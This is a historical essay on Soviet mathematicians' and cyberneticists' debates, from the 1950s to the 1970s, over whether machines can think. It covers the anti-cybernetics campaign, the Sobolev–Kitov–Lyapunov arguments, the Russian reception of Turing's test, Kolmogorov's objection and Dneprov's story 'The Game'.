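# Soviet mathematicians and cyberneticists on whether machines can think, 1950s–1970s

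## How cybernetics became permissible in the Soviet Union, 1950–1961

From the mid-1950s to the late 1970s, leading Soviet scientists argued in public about whether a machine could think, and if so whether it might also feel, create, outdo its builders or escape their control. Mathematicians did most of the arguing, joined by engineers, philosophers and a heart surgeon. They shared an interest in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched the subject with a book in 1948. Soviet philosophers and journalists denounced it for the first half of the 1950s, but in October 1961 a Communist Party congress named it among the main tools for building communism. This reversal shaped the vocabulary scientists used to write about thinking machines, and the limits they worked within, both in the years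 before the congress and for years afterwards.

### The vocabulary

Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, gave a plain account of cybernetics in the Moscow journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), the country's main philosophical periodical. *O některých problémech kybernetiky* (Berg 1960), the Czech version of that article, defines cybernetics as the science of the laws by which complex dynamic systems are controlled. By a dynamic system Berg meant a set of simpler parts that act on one another and whose state changes over time, and by control he meant changing that state by acting on the system from outside. In his account, control always follows the same steps. Something collects information about the process, and a channel carries it to a controlling organ, which may be a brain or an automatic device. The organ transforms the information according to certain rules and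 a set aim, and a command goes out to whatever does the work. Berg took cybernetics to be the study of this shared pattern, which he found in a factory line, in an army or a bank, and in a living body that keeps itself alive while its surroundings change.

A feedback device returns part of its output to its input and so regulates itself despite changes outside it. A thermostat regulates room temperature this way, and Wiener liked to compare it with the organs that hold body temperature steady.

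An automaton is a real or mathematical device that moves from state to state by fixed or random rules. A digital computer is an automaton with a very large number of states. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can carry out step by step without judgement. A computer program is an algorithm written so that a machine can run it.

The physiologist Ivan Pavlov's term "higher nervous activity" was the standard Soviet name for the brain processes behind learning, behaviour and thought. Pavlov explained behaviour through reflexes, which are responses of the nervous system to stimuli. An animal is born with some reflexes and acquires others, called conditioned reflexes, when a new stimulus repeatedly accompanies or just precedes one to which it already responds. Pavlov held that speech gives people a second system of signals and, with it, the power to generalise.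 By 1950 Soviet philosophers had made his teaching the final authority on the brain, so anyone who proposed a different model, such as an electronic one, had to contend with it.

### The press campaign

Dmitry Pospelov, who watched these events as a young man and later became a leading figure in Soviet artificial intelligence, wrote the opening essay of the collection by Pospelov and Fet (1998), *Очерки истории информатики в России*. His account begins a little before cybernetics, with an attack on mathematical logic in *Voprosy filosofii* in March 1950. The attack targeted Russian translations of textbooks by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann and by Alfred Tarski. The attackers assured readers that they wanted only to cut out the reactionary tendency in mathematical logic, not to "liquidate" the field. Sofya Yanovskaya, who had edited the translations, had to publish a letter in the same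 issue excusing her ideological oversights. The next targets were physiologists who departed from Pavlov.

Cybernetics got its turn by degrees. In May 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov made fun of American excitement over "thinking machines" in the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, without using the word cybernetics. In 1952 the same paper carried an open attack by Mikhail Yaroshevsky, under a headline that called cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists. The philosopher Bernard Bykhovsky followed in a popular science magazine, and in October 1953 *Voprosy filosofii* ran "Whom does cybernetics serve?" by someone who signed himself "Materialist". The 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* then gave the verdict as a definition: cybernetics was "a reactionary pseudoscience". ("Bourgeois pseudoscience", the phrase under which people tend to remember the campaign, has the sense right.)

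The whole campaign came to only about ten hostile texts, eight of which Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint in *Анатолий Иванович Китов*. Stalin seems to have taken no part in it; Yury Zhdanov, who ran the Party's science department, later insisted that Stalin had never opposed cybernetics. But Soviet readers took an article in *Voprosy filosofii* as the official view, and a dictionary entry even more so. The pressure also reached the abstracts journal for mathematics. Its contributors had instructions to summarise foreign papers without passing judgement, yet, as Pospelov recalls, its summaries of work on cybernetics echoed the dictionary entry.

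### The philosophical case against thinking machines

Critics heaped abuse on cybernetics, but they also argued against it from dialectical materialism, the official philosophy that Soviet ideologists had built from Marx, Engels and Lenin. Three tenets of this philosophy came up repeatedly in the dispute over machines.

According to the first, matter is primary and produces mind, and thought is an activity of the brain, a highly organised piece of matter. This was an argument against souls and spirits, but much less clearly one against thinking computers, since computers are also organised matter.

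The second tenet is the passage of quantity into quality. Changes in amount build up until a new kind of thing appears with its own laws, as water turns to steam when heated. Life therefore obeys laws beyond those of physics, and society obeys laws beyond those of biology. Explaining a higher form of matter wholly by a lower one was the error of "mechanicism", the main charge against Wiener. Bykhovsky complained that the American behaviourists had turned man into a talking animal and that the cyberneticists had now turned him into a talking machine. The British anatomist John Young had compared the 15 billion cells of the brain with the 23,000 valves of the largest computer. Materialist considered the numbers irrelevant because the brain and the computer differed in quality.

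This law can be used to argue for thinking machines as well as against them. If enough quantity brings a new quality, a machine with enough parts might acquire one too. Yaroshevsky thought his opponents reasoned in roughly this way, since in their view only the number of components still separated a calculator from a cortex. He ridiculed the idea and replied that any computer is simpler than the simplest single-celled organism, which feeds, reproduces and reacts to irritation.

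Engels supplied the third tenet. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he defined life as the mode of existence of protein bodies, which consists in their constantly renewing their own chemical parts. Because this definition tied life to a particular material, anyone who accepted it and also held that only living things think could rule out thought in machines of metal and glass without examining one. Kolmogorov later criticized the definition directly.

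Two of the critics' points were stronger than the rest. Yaroshevsky wrote that a lifeless machine only saves time and cannot grasp the sense of a calculation, meaning what the numbers stand for and why one handles them in this way. This was a serious objection, and in 1954 one of the main defenders of cybernetics said something close to it. Yaroshevsky also attacked the claim that a machine could guarantee its own results because it contained two counters that checked each other. He argued that if both counters have the same design flaw, they will agree on the same wrong answer. This is correct, though it is also true of two people with the same prejudice.

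Much of the rest was political. Materialist allowed that Julien La Mettrie, the French author of *Man a Machine*, had been progressive in comparing people with machines in the eighteenth century, because the comparison was directed against belief in God. He considered the same comparison reactionary when Americans made it, arguing that capitalists dreamed of factories without workers and therefore without strikes. Wiener had written with some alarm that automation would leave the average person with nothing to sell, and his critics quoted this warning as if he were recommending it. Evidence about brains or computers seems unlikely to have changed a verdict reached in this way.

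### Why the computers went on

None of the critics opposed the use of computers as fast calculators. Materialist praised the machines at length, writing that they made no mistakes, spared engineers months of calculation on bridges and tall buildings, and were in use in the Soviet Union too. But he condemned any step from fast arithmetic to a theory of brains or societies.

The armed forces badly needed fast calculating machines. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a computer running in 1951, which Pospelov considered the first in continental Europe. Isaac Bruk's group produced two more in 1952. The first "Strela" followed in 1953, and the "Ural" series from 1954. The state usually gave work this important to several organisations at once.

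Even the first Soviet monograph on the theory of computers and programming required a security clearance to read. Wiener's book was also kept in closed stacks, because of his idea that the same general scheme could describe machines, animals and economies. As an unintended result, the people who had both access to restricted libraries and a practical reason to read these books were largely officers and engineers in closed institutes. Pospelov points out that military men wrote all the first open Soviet books on cybernetics, computers and programming. He believes their pressure, with support from members of the Academy of Sciences, saved cybernetics from being crushed as genetics had been. He is a partisan witness, but the authorship of the books supports his account.

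### The turn of 1955

One of these officers was Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer who came across Wiener's book in the secret library of a design bureau and decided it was serious science. From 1954 he headed the first computing centre of the Ministry of Defence. He worked with Alexei Lyapunov, a mathematician who led the programming group at the Academy's Mathematical Institute and had given Moscow University's first course on programming. Their third author was Sergei Sobolev, who held the university's chair of computational mathematics. His reputation from theoretical work for the atomic bomb made his name useful to the paper.

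The three wrote a reply to Materialist and took it to the journal that had published him. The editors did not object, but asked them to get permission from the Party's Central Committee. Officials there found the initiative timely but wanted to see support from the scientific public first, since in those years the Party preferred to act on opinions that others had already expressed. So Kitov and Lyapunov spent about a year and a half giving talks at institutes, universities and military establishments. They won over the logician Andrei Markov, several specialists in automatic control, and Leonid Krushinsky, an authority on animal behaviour. Pospelov remembers a university seminar in 1954 at which philosophers and biologists attacked Lyapunov so fiercely that the organisers called two long breaks so that the two sides could settle some of the objections in private.

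Lyapunov was careful in these talks. At the Energy Institute in June 1954, he said several times that when a machine appears to act intelligently, the person who wrote its program has done the real creative work, a view close to Yaroshevsky's.

Meanwhile, cybernetics had gained a defender among the ideologists, Ernst Kolman, a Czech Marxist philosopher then living in Moscow. He had spent years policing other people's science for the Party, but in November 1954 he defended cybernetics in a lecture at the Academy of Social Sciences, where the audience expected the usual condemnation.

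The journal's editorial board discussed both manuscripts early in 1955 and published them together in the July–August issue. In "The Main Features of Cybernetics", Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov described the science and its uses, and compared the computer with the nervous system but insisted on a radical qualitative difference between them. Kolman's "What Is Cybernetics?" supplied the quotations from the Marxist classics. Neither piece mentioned Materialist. When the publishers reprinted the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* that year, they left out the entry on cybernetics. Only a few months earlier, the journal of Moscow University had published T. K. Gladkov's essay on cybernetics as a "pseudoscience about machines, animals, man and society".

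### Berg's council and the Party's blessing

Cybernetics then acquired institutions and respectable authors. Andrei Kolmogorov, a professor at Moscow University who had given probability theory its axioms and was probably the most admired Soviet mathematician alive, wrote the article on cybernetics for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. He opened with Wiener, an American, which was unusual for a work whose editors liked to put Soviet achievements first. He was definite that control in machines, organisms and groups of organisms has enough in common to support a single theory, but cautioned that only the first steps towards it had been taken.

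In 1958 Lyapunov published the first volume of *Problems of Cybernetics*, a series that ran to 41 issues. He also led a seminar at the university where mathematicians met with physiologists and linguists. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in Russian the same year, ten years after the original. The editors had cut every passage that a reader could take as criticism of the Soviet order or its economy. Wiener's second book, which had caused controversy in the United States by criticising capitalist life, also came out in Russian.

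Berg had been deputy minister of defence for radio electronics from 1953 to 1957, and he knew how to get things through the bureaucracy. In April 1959 he sent the Academy's presidium a report edited by Lyapunov, and the presidium set up the Scientific Council on Cybernetics with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy. The council coordinated research across fields. It also protected geneticists, structural linguists and physiologists outside the Pavlov school, who could carry on as biological, linguistic or physiological cyberneticists while their own disciplines were still out of favour.

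Berg's 1960 article is a fair guide to what an influential author could print by then. Berg wrote that the long delay in accepting cybernetics had plainly harmed Soviet science and technology, and that the country should learn from it. He did not name those responsible, and attributed the mistrust to Wiener's muddled philosophy and to a Western press that had vulgarised his ideas. He applied cybernetics to the economy, to medicine and to any organised group of people with a task, but took great care not to present it as a philosophy. He called the very question of whether it might replace dialectical materialism illegitimate, on the grounds that cybernetics studies only the mechanism of control and not the economic, aesthetic or social sides of things.

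Whether machines can think was an awkward subject because it was both a technical question, open to mathematicians, and a question about matter and mind, which was the province of philosophers. "The Main Features of Cybernetics" (1955) included a disclaimer to avoid this difficulty. Kolmogorov included no such disclaimer in his 1961 lecture.

In 1961 Berg's council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Twenty-Second Party Congress endorsed cybernetics. Khrushchev declared its development imperative. Ambitious people in many fields began to describe their existing work as cybernetic. Lyapunov, however, did not get the cybernetics institute he had been planning in Moscow, because Khrushchev was refusing to build new research institutes in the capital. In 1962 Lyapunov left for Novosibirsk.

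Kiev did get its institute, directed by Viktor Glushkov, an algebraist who had read the 1955 article while living in Sverdlovsk and moved to Kiev to work on computers. As early as 1957 he was listing theorem proving and machine translation among the tasks that computers should take on. Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon in the same city, ran a department of biological cybernetics at Glushkov's institute alongside his clinic, and tried to work out there how to build a model of a mind.

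## Lyapunov, Sobolev and Kitov: thought as information processing

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov based "The Main Features of Cybernetics" (1955) on the idea that a nervous system and a computer both take in information, transform it by rules and act on the result. Their claims about how much of thinking this covers are bolder in some paragraphs than in others. A shorter, freer Czech version appeared as Sobolew, Kitov and Ljapunov's *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956). Flores (2022) published an English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics* and credited Kitov as the article's main author.

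### Information and control

Lyapunov, Sobolev and Kitov used "information" to mean data about the outcome of events that the receiver did not know in advance. A message carries information because it is one of several that might have arrived. They applied the word to the effect of the surroundings on an animal, what a person learns, telephone messages and the numbers inside a computer. They hoped the concept would do for science what energy had done when it let physicists treat all of nature from one point of view and drop theories such as phlogiston.

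They took their measure of information from the American engineer Claude Shannon. If *n* messages are equally likely, receiving one of them gives log₂ *n* bits. Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*, the Czech version of the companion article, explained this with a book of 1,024 pages, one of which has a picture. A reader who turns the pages one by one may need 1,024 looks. A reader who checks whether the picture is in one half of the book, then keeps halving the part that contains it, needs only ten yes-or-no answers, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. For messages with unequal probabilities *p*, the measure becomes *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, and a coin with two heads gives none. Kolman noted that the procedure does not depend on what the picture shows. That the measure ignores content later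 mattered for the argument about thought.

In the 1955 article, control means using a little energy that carries information to direct a lot of energy that does work. A telephone call can stop a factory or pass on holiday greetings, and the energy in the wire does not account for the difference. Berg later described the same loop of reports and commands. Lyapunov, Sobolev and Kitov concluded that a regulator, the part that turns reports into commands, is a device for transforming information, and that its basic characteristic is the law by which it does so. They placed these laws on a scale from the linear ones of the simplest mechanical regulators to "the most complex laws of human thought". They did not dwell on this, but it is probably the boldest step in the article, since it puts a thinking person and the governor of a steam engine on the same scale.

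### The computer as a self-acting system

They saw the computer as more than a fast calculator because of two features. The first is that it can choose its next step based on the results so far. Sobolev and Lyapunov later gave the simple example of raising a number *a* to the power 128. The program squares *a*, then keeps squaring the result. It checks its count of squarings after each one and stops after the seventh.

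The second feature is that the machine stores its program as numbers, in the same memory as its data, and can therefore do arithmetic on its own instructions. It can evaluate an intermediate result by some criterion and, in the English translation, "work out for itself a program of further work" from general principles in its initial program. The authors called this a self-organising process and said that its course depends on the input data, the initial program and the machine's logical design. The programmer therefore need not foresee each step, but still writes the rules that produce the steps.

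All this comes down to choices between two values. In binary notation 25 is 11001, and each digit of a sum or product is a function of the digits that went in. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov pointed out that multiplication, together with an addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, is enough to express any such function. (They mistakenly claimed the same for multiplication with "logical" addition, in which 1 + 1 = 1. Those two operations always give 1 when every input is 1, so negation is also needed.) A logic machine can therefore consist entirely of relays that are either on or off.

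### Relays and neurons

Nerve cells behave in a similar way. A neuron is either at rest or firing, and the strength of the stimulus hardly affects the course of the firing. For a short time afterwards nothing can excite the cell. It fires again when the number of impulses arriving from neighbouring cells at nearly the same moment passes a threshold. Lyapunov, Sobolev and Kitov warned that this picture was very simplified, because the threshold may also depend on where the connections lie and because some connections inhibit the cell.

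After comparing the parts of computers and brains, they compared their functions. Both have memory, though a computer's can be erased before each task and a healthy brain's cannot. One can program a machine to respond to a signal more reliably the more often the signal comes, and to lose the response if the signal stops, much as a conditioned reflex forms and fades. Their boldest claim, given the place of speech in Pavlov's teaching, was that the machine's commands and memory addresses formed a "quite primitive semblance of a language", which they argued allowed it to carry out some of the logical processes peculiar to people.

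### Where the 1955 article held back

Lyapunov, Sobolev and Kitov put "thinking" in quotation marks when they wrote about a computer's capacity for it. They quoted Wiener's remark that a mechanical brain does not secrete thought as the liver secretes bile, and that information is neither matter nor energy. Wiener was criticizing a crude materialism, but the three drew a safer conclusion, that any "thinking" in the machine comes from the information people put into it, above all the program. Lyapunov had said much the same in his 1954 talks.

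They added that "machines do not and certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands. They thought a machine could give only a very crude scheme of narrow thought processes in their simplest forms, without creativity. But in the same passage they predicted that machines would take on ever more complex processes of thought and had boundless prospects as instruments.

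The authors gave four grounds for the limit, of uneven strength.

- The brain has an enormous number of possible connections, so many that Pavlov thought a person uses hardly half of them in a lifetime. This is a difference of amount.
- Its wiring is partly random within each region, whereas the wiring of a computer is fixed. The authors themselves said "nowadays" here, so the point is about the machines of 1955.
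- It survives the loss of single cells, while one failed part among hundreds of thousands can stop a computer. That too is a fact about engineering at the time.
- It develops itself without end through creative work. Here they wrote "never", but offered no argument.

The fourth point is the only one that could support a permanent barrier, and the two translations differ over it. In the English version, a machine will never *fully* realise this capacity for self-development, and creativity is virtually out of its reach "in full". That leaves room for machines with some of it. In the condensed Czech version, a machine cannot do creative work at all. In both versions, the authors consider full replacement of the brain unthinkable.

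### Kitov on formal mental work

Kitov gave the question a firmer basis the following year in his textbook *Electronic Digital Computers* (1956), from which Glushkov liked to say he had first learned about computers. Kitov explained that machines took over calculation first because it is laborious and completely reducible to algorithms. It followed that a machine can do any work for which someone has an algorithm or knows the rules for finding one. He called such work the formal kinds of mental labour and gave problems in formal logic as the classic example. Researchers were already trying to formalise railway timetables, production planning and factory management. Kitov set apart work that depends mainly on inspiration and intuition, such as writing literature or music.

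Kitov's main example was translation. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 words and six rules. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and three code numbers that determined how the program handled the word. Kitov traced how the rules applied to a sentence about geometry, *velichina ugla opredelyaetsya otnosheniem dliny dugi k radiusu*.

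The program finds the word *ugla*, "of the angle", in two pieces, the stem *ugol-* and the ending *-a*. The stem has two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and its first code is 121. For this code, the program checks the second code of the piece that follows, taking the first equivalent if it is 221 and the second if it is 222. The ending *-a* has 222, so the program takes "angle". The ending has the equivalent "of" and a first code of 131. For this code, the program checks the third code of the preceding piece. If it is 23, the program takes the second equivalent and keeps the order. Otherwise it takes the first equivalent and reverses the order. The stem's third code is 25, so the program takes "of" and puts it in front of "angle".

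In the last two words, *k radiusu*, both the preposition *k* and the ending *-u* mean "to". Because *k* had the third code 23, the program used the second equivalent of the ending, which the dictionary left blank, and printed "to" only once. The result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

The program had about 2,400 instructions and took five to eight seconds per sentence. Linguists and engineers had spent a year and a half on the preparation. Kitov thought the trial proved that machines could translate scientific texts in practice, but it proved less than that, because the organisers had chosen only words with at most two equivalents. He also passed on an estimate that arbitrary Russian text would need only about a hundred rules, which was far too low. A Moscow group working on the BESM computer had copied the stages a human translator goes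 through, from looking up words to building the Russian sentence, but left the final editing to a person.

Kitov's principle is hard to dispute because it is conditional. If a kind of mental work has exact rules, a machine can follow them. The principle does not establish which kinds have such rules, and Kitov did not try to prove that composing music has none.

### Does processing information amount to thinking?

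The translation program correctly chooses "angle" over "coal" without any knowledge of geometry or fuel, because the linguists who assigned the codes had that knowledge. Yaroshevsky had complained in 1952 that a machine cannot grasp the sense of its own calculations, and neither Kitov's account nor a measure of information that ignores content resolves this objection. Watt's governor also processes information by the definitions of 1955, but nobody supposes that it thinks. Processing information may therefore be necessary for thought, but it cannot be sufficient. The dispute was over whether a more complicated rule could supply what was missing.

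Kolman said it would not. His example was a British toy, an iron mouse in an aluminium box with 25 cells, controlled by an electronic machine. On its first run the mouse tried every direction and took 120 seconds to find a piece of iron bacon. On the second it went straight there in 15 seconds. The makers hired the toy out to schools to demonstrate conditioned reflexes. Kolman found it ridiculous to say that the mouse or the machine had formed a reflex or had a memory. He would say only that lasting electrical connections had formed in the machine, which made the extra movements unnecessary.

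He defended the comparison between machine and brain as an analogy. James Clerk Maxwell had used the flow of an incompressible fluid to work out the theory of electricity without believing that electricity was a fluid. Similarly, one could use the same mathematics to study forgetting in people and storage in machines, provided one remembered that the processes are not identical. The characteristics of a machine's store stay constant, whereas a person who memorises nonsense syllables begins to connect them, so the pattern of forgetting changes with time.

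Kolman did not keep to his own distinction. A couple of pages after denying that the mouse had a memory, he wrote that "memory" was the most fitting name for a computer's storage unit. Wiener had told a French magazine in 1951 that whether a machine thinks is only a matter of definition, and Kolman dismissed this as pragmatism. But only a definition seems to separate a lasting connection that changes behaviour from a very simple memory. Kolman's stronger argument came from mathematics. Soviet logicians had proved that for some classes of problems no single algorithm can solve every case, and he inferred that machines could never wholly replace a mathematician. He still expected them to take over part of our mental work, extending the brain as tools had extended the hand.

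### Lyapunov's control systems

Lyapunov looked to control systems for common ground between organisms and machines. Sobolew and Ljapunov (1959), in *Kybernetika a přírodověda*, the Czech translation of a 1958 article in *Voprosy filosofii*, listed four current definitions of cybernetics and declined to choose between them, since each described one side of the same subject. They found the same loop of commands and reports in animals and computers.

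This gave researchers two kinds of task. One was to work out the algorithm that an existing system follows, as a physiologist does with a nervous system, a geneticist with heredity and a commander with the enemy. The other was to design an algorithm and build something that carries it out. To automate steel welding, for instance, researchers would have to study how experienced welders react to the signs they watch for, write this down as rules and put the rules into a machine.

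Sobolev and Lyapunov took their biological evidence from illness. Some patients can speak sensibly and understand written words, but cannot understand the same words when spoken. Some multilingual people lose just one language, occasionally their mother tongue. The two men inferred that speech depends on several separate flows of information in the brain, and that disease can disrupt one and spare the others.

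They treated heredity in the same way. The structure of nucleic acid molecules holds hereditary information in discrete form, and one molecule may contain as much as a thick book. This structure determines which proteins a cell makes, and through them the organism's visible features. Although genetics was still out of favour, Sobolev and Lyapunov used this account in print against the doctrine that organisms pass on mainly useful, acquired traits. For that to happen, information about the body would have to reach the germ cells, and nobody had found such a flow or even looked for one.

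In the early 1960s Lyapunov condensed this view into a definition of life as a highly stable state of matter that uses information, coded in the states of individual molecules, to produce reactions that preserve it. Engels had defined life in terms of protein, which Lyapunov's definition does not mention.

### Lyapunov on machine thought

The 1958 article is much more open to the idea of thinking machines than the 1955 one. Sobolev and Lyapunov refused to equate consciousness with the work of a machine. They also refused to draw a sharp boundary between mental work that a machine can do and mental work that only people can do, because nobody could yet say where it lay. They compared consciousness to a straight line and the work of a machine to a segment of it. Any point on the line lies in some segment starting from zero, but no segment contains the whole line. In the same way, one can transfer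 any particular act of consciousness to a machine, but could hardly build a machine that takes over every function of human consciousness.

This image is not a proof. It assumes that acts of human thought go on without end, as a line does. One person performs a finite number of them in a lifetime, so a long enough segment would cover them all. The claim is more plausible for humanity as a whole, which keeps finding new things to think about.

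They also answered the argument from unsolvable problems. A mathematician can often find solvable special cases of a problem that has no general algorithm, but they argued that a powerful machine could find them too, by trial. They thought it too early to say whether brain and machine differed in principle or only in power. In their view, machines were already better at working fast, storing what a task needs, completely forgetting the rest, and running through many logical variants. People were better at adapting, forming new concepts and noticing unexpected regularities, but Sobolev and Lyapunov wrote that this was so "today", whereas the 1955 article had said "never".

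They knew of machines that had done things their builders had not planned. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built the homeostat, a device that rewired itself at random whenever it could not reach a stable state, and so arrived at arrangements unknown to its designer. In the United States, they reported, a computer had monitored the crew of a blast furnace for several months, filled in the missing values in its own control programs, and then run the furnace alone. A machine that learned from several crews might find better methods than one that learned from only one.

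It is hard to separate Lyapunov's own opinion here from that of Sobolev, who later defended machine creativity in public. Lyapunov had told audiences in 1954 that the creative work belonged to the programmer, and the 1958 article does not withdraw that claim. The article leaves open whether a machine could think in the full sense, and treats this as a question for cybernetics, rather than philosophers, to settle with further evidence.

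## Turing's imitation game in Russian

Sobolev and Lyapunov wanted cybernetics to settle whether a machine could think, but did not say what evidence would settle it. The English mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in 1950, and his proposal was on sale in Russian from 1960. Within about a year, Kolmogorov called the test too narrow, and a science fiction writer published a story meant to show that even a perfect imitation of thinking proves nothing.

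### The game and the question it replaced

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a game. Answering the question directly would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could decide the matter, which Turing considered absurd.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in another room and has to work out which of the other two is the man and which the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so their voices don't give them away. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most people discuss a simpler version, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person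 and tries to tell them apart. Turing expected that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample conversations, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the player answers that it would spoil the metre. "A winter's day" would scan, but the player says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The player replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. In another sample, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits half a minute and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A computer could add the numbers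 correctly at once, so it would have to answer more slowly and less accurately to pass.

Turing's friend and fellow logician Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to make philosophers and scientists take the idea of intelligent machines seriously. Much of the paper consists of replies to objections, including the argument from unsolvable problems, which Kolman later used as well. Turing, who had himself proved that such problems exist, answered that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of the same limits.

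### The Russian edition of 1960

The state publishing house for physics and mathematics in Moscow issued Turing's paper as a 112-page book. Yuli Danilov translated it, and Sofya Yanovskaya edited it and wrote the introduction. The title was *Может ли машина мыслить?* ("Can a Machine Think?"), a question that Turing had called too meaningless to deserve discussion. An American anthology, *The World of Mathematics*, had reprinted the paper under this title in 1956, next to John von Neumann's lecture "The General and Logical Theory of Automata". The Russian book also contains the lecture, so the publishers probably worked from the anthology.

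Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a person, while von Neumann compared computers with nervous systems and asked how an automaton could build a copy of itself, or something more complicated than itself. Kolmogorov took up both subjects in his lecture the following year.

Yanovskaya was a natural choice as editor. She had been a political commissar in the Red Army during the civil war before she became a historian and philosopher of mathematics at Moscow University. Bashmakova, Demidov and Uspenskiĭ (1996), in *Sof'ya Aleksandrovna Yanovskaya*, describe how she organised the translation of Western logic textbooks and wrote interpretive introductions to them. This work was risky, as the attack on the textbooks in 1950 had shown. The logician Boris Trakhtenbrot (1997), in *In Memory of S. A. Yanovskaya*, writes that she helped to establish and defend mathematical logic in the Soviet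 Union.

In her introduction to Turing she compared what people and machines can do, so Soviet readers met his game alongside a discussion of how far the comparison could go. Bashmakova and her co-authors consider this an original contribution to the philosophy of cybernetics.

The circle of Soviet logicians was small. *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible* (Tatarchenko, Yermakova and De Mol, 2021) follows the career of Vladimir Uspensky, who wrote his dissertation on the theory of algorithms in Yanovskaya's section of the university, a minor one with few students. His teacher, Kolmogorov, also edited the mathematics list of the publishing house for foreign literature. These logicians already regarded Turing as one of the founders of the theory of algorithms. His views on thinking reached a wider public through a small book published in 1960, which Коломийцев still cited 55 years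 later in *Тест Тьюринга и искусственное мышление в начале XXI века* (2015). A new translation published in 2018 has a title closer to Turing's own.

### Kolmogorov's objection

Kolmogorov commented on Turing in his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life". Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968) opened their collection of articles on disputed questions, *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, with a popular account of the lecture. Kolmogorov asked whether people could create artificial living beings that reproduce, evolve, and have emotions, will and thought. He found Turing's question elegant, and simpler and shorter than his own, but thought it missed the point. Turing asked in effect whether one can build a machine that nobody can tell from a person, whereas Kolmogorov wanted to know whether one can create new beings as highly organised as people and perhaps quite unlike them.

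In the same lecture he argued that space travel might soon bring people into contact with living and thinking beings whose structure differs from anything on Earth. Such a being could be an excellent mathematician and still fail Turing's test because it didn't know human references such as Mr Pickwick, who comes up in Turing's sample dialogue.

Turing had foreseen the objection and called it a very strong one, but he replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did learn to play the game well. He offered success in the game as sufficient for calling a machine intelligent and never claimed that it was necessary, so Kolmogorov's point does not refute him. It does count against using the game as a research goal, because anyone who builds a machine to win it must spend effort on disguise, such as slow and faulty arithmetic. Kolmogorov's criterion, part of his definition of thinking by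 what a system does, kept Turing's conversation and dropped the disguise. He held that if one can discuss problems of science or literature intelligently with a system, one should grant that it thinks.

### Dneprov's stadium

The popular science magazine *Znanie-sila* (Knowledge Is Power) published Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game" in its fifth issue of 1961. Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist who began publishing science fiction in 1958. Some of his other stories are about machines that escape their makers' control.

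Dneprov's *The Game* (1961) is set at a Soviet congress of young mathematicians. A Professor Zarubin invites the delegates to play what he calls a purely mathematical game, and all 1,400 agree. On a Sunday morning they gather at the Lenin Stadium, where orange lines divide the grass into squares and rectangles. Each team sits in its own section in a fixed order, and every team and player has a binary number.

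At ten o'clock Zarubin begins reading binary numbers to one delegate, Albert Sagirov. Sagirov passes each number to the person on his right, on his left or behind him, depending on its first digits. Most of the others add their own number to the one they receive, and the sum determines who gets it next. The narrator, who sits between two teams, cuts each number down to its first four digits and passes these on. At one edge of the field Zarubin's helper writes down whatever the player in the corner tells him.

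This goes on for hours in the heat. By the third hour the narrator has handled at least seventy numbers and has no idea what they are for. A student from Saratov, who has been taking numbers from him, feels dizzy and leaves, so he gives her numbers to the man on her left. Fifteen minutes later Zarubin announces that the game is over.

The next day the congress meets to debate whether mathematical machines can think. Zarubin asks the delegates what they did at the stadium, and nobody knows. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and the delegates laugh. Then he reads out a Portuguese sentence, which says that the greatest results come from small but constant efforts, and tells them that they translated it into Russian the day before. Only the last word was nonsense, because someone had left early. The delegates had acted as the switches and memory cells of a Ural computer. The Georgians held the program,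 the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary.

At the narrator's rate, the whole stadium would have passed on about 100,000 numbers, probably far too few for a real translation program, in which a single instruction can set off a long series of switchings. However, the argument does not depend on the speed.

### The argument and the gap in it

Zarubin's reasoning comes to this:

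1. The people in the stadium did what the parts of an Ural do when it runs the program.
2. Together they translated the sentence.
3. None of them understood the sentence, or even knew that they were translating.
4. So no operation in the process requires any understanding.
5. In a real computer valves and magnetic cores do these operations, and nobody supposes that a valve can think.
6. So the computer does not think, and even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

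The first five steps are hard to fault, but the sixth does not follow from them, because they show only that no part of the machine understands Portuguese, and the conclusion is about the whole machine. A delegate called Anton Golovin immediately objects that nobody ever claimed a single neuron has thoughts, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Golovin sits down after Zarubin replies that, in that case, the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people who produced them, something like Hegel's world reason.

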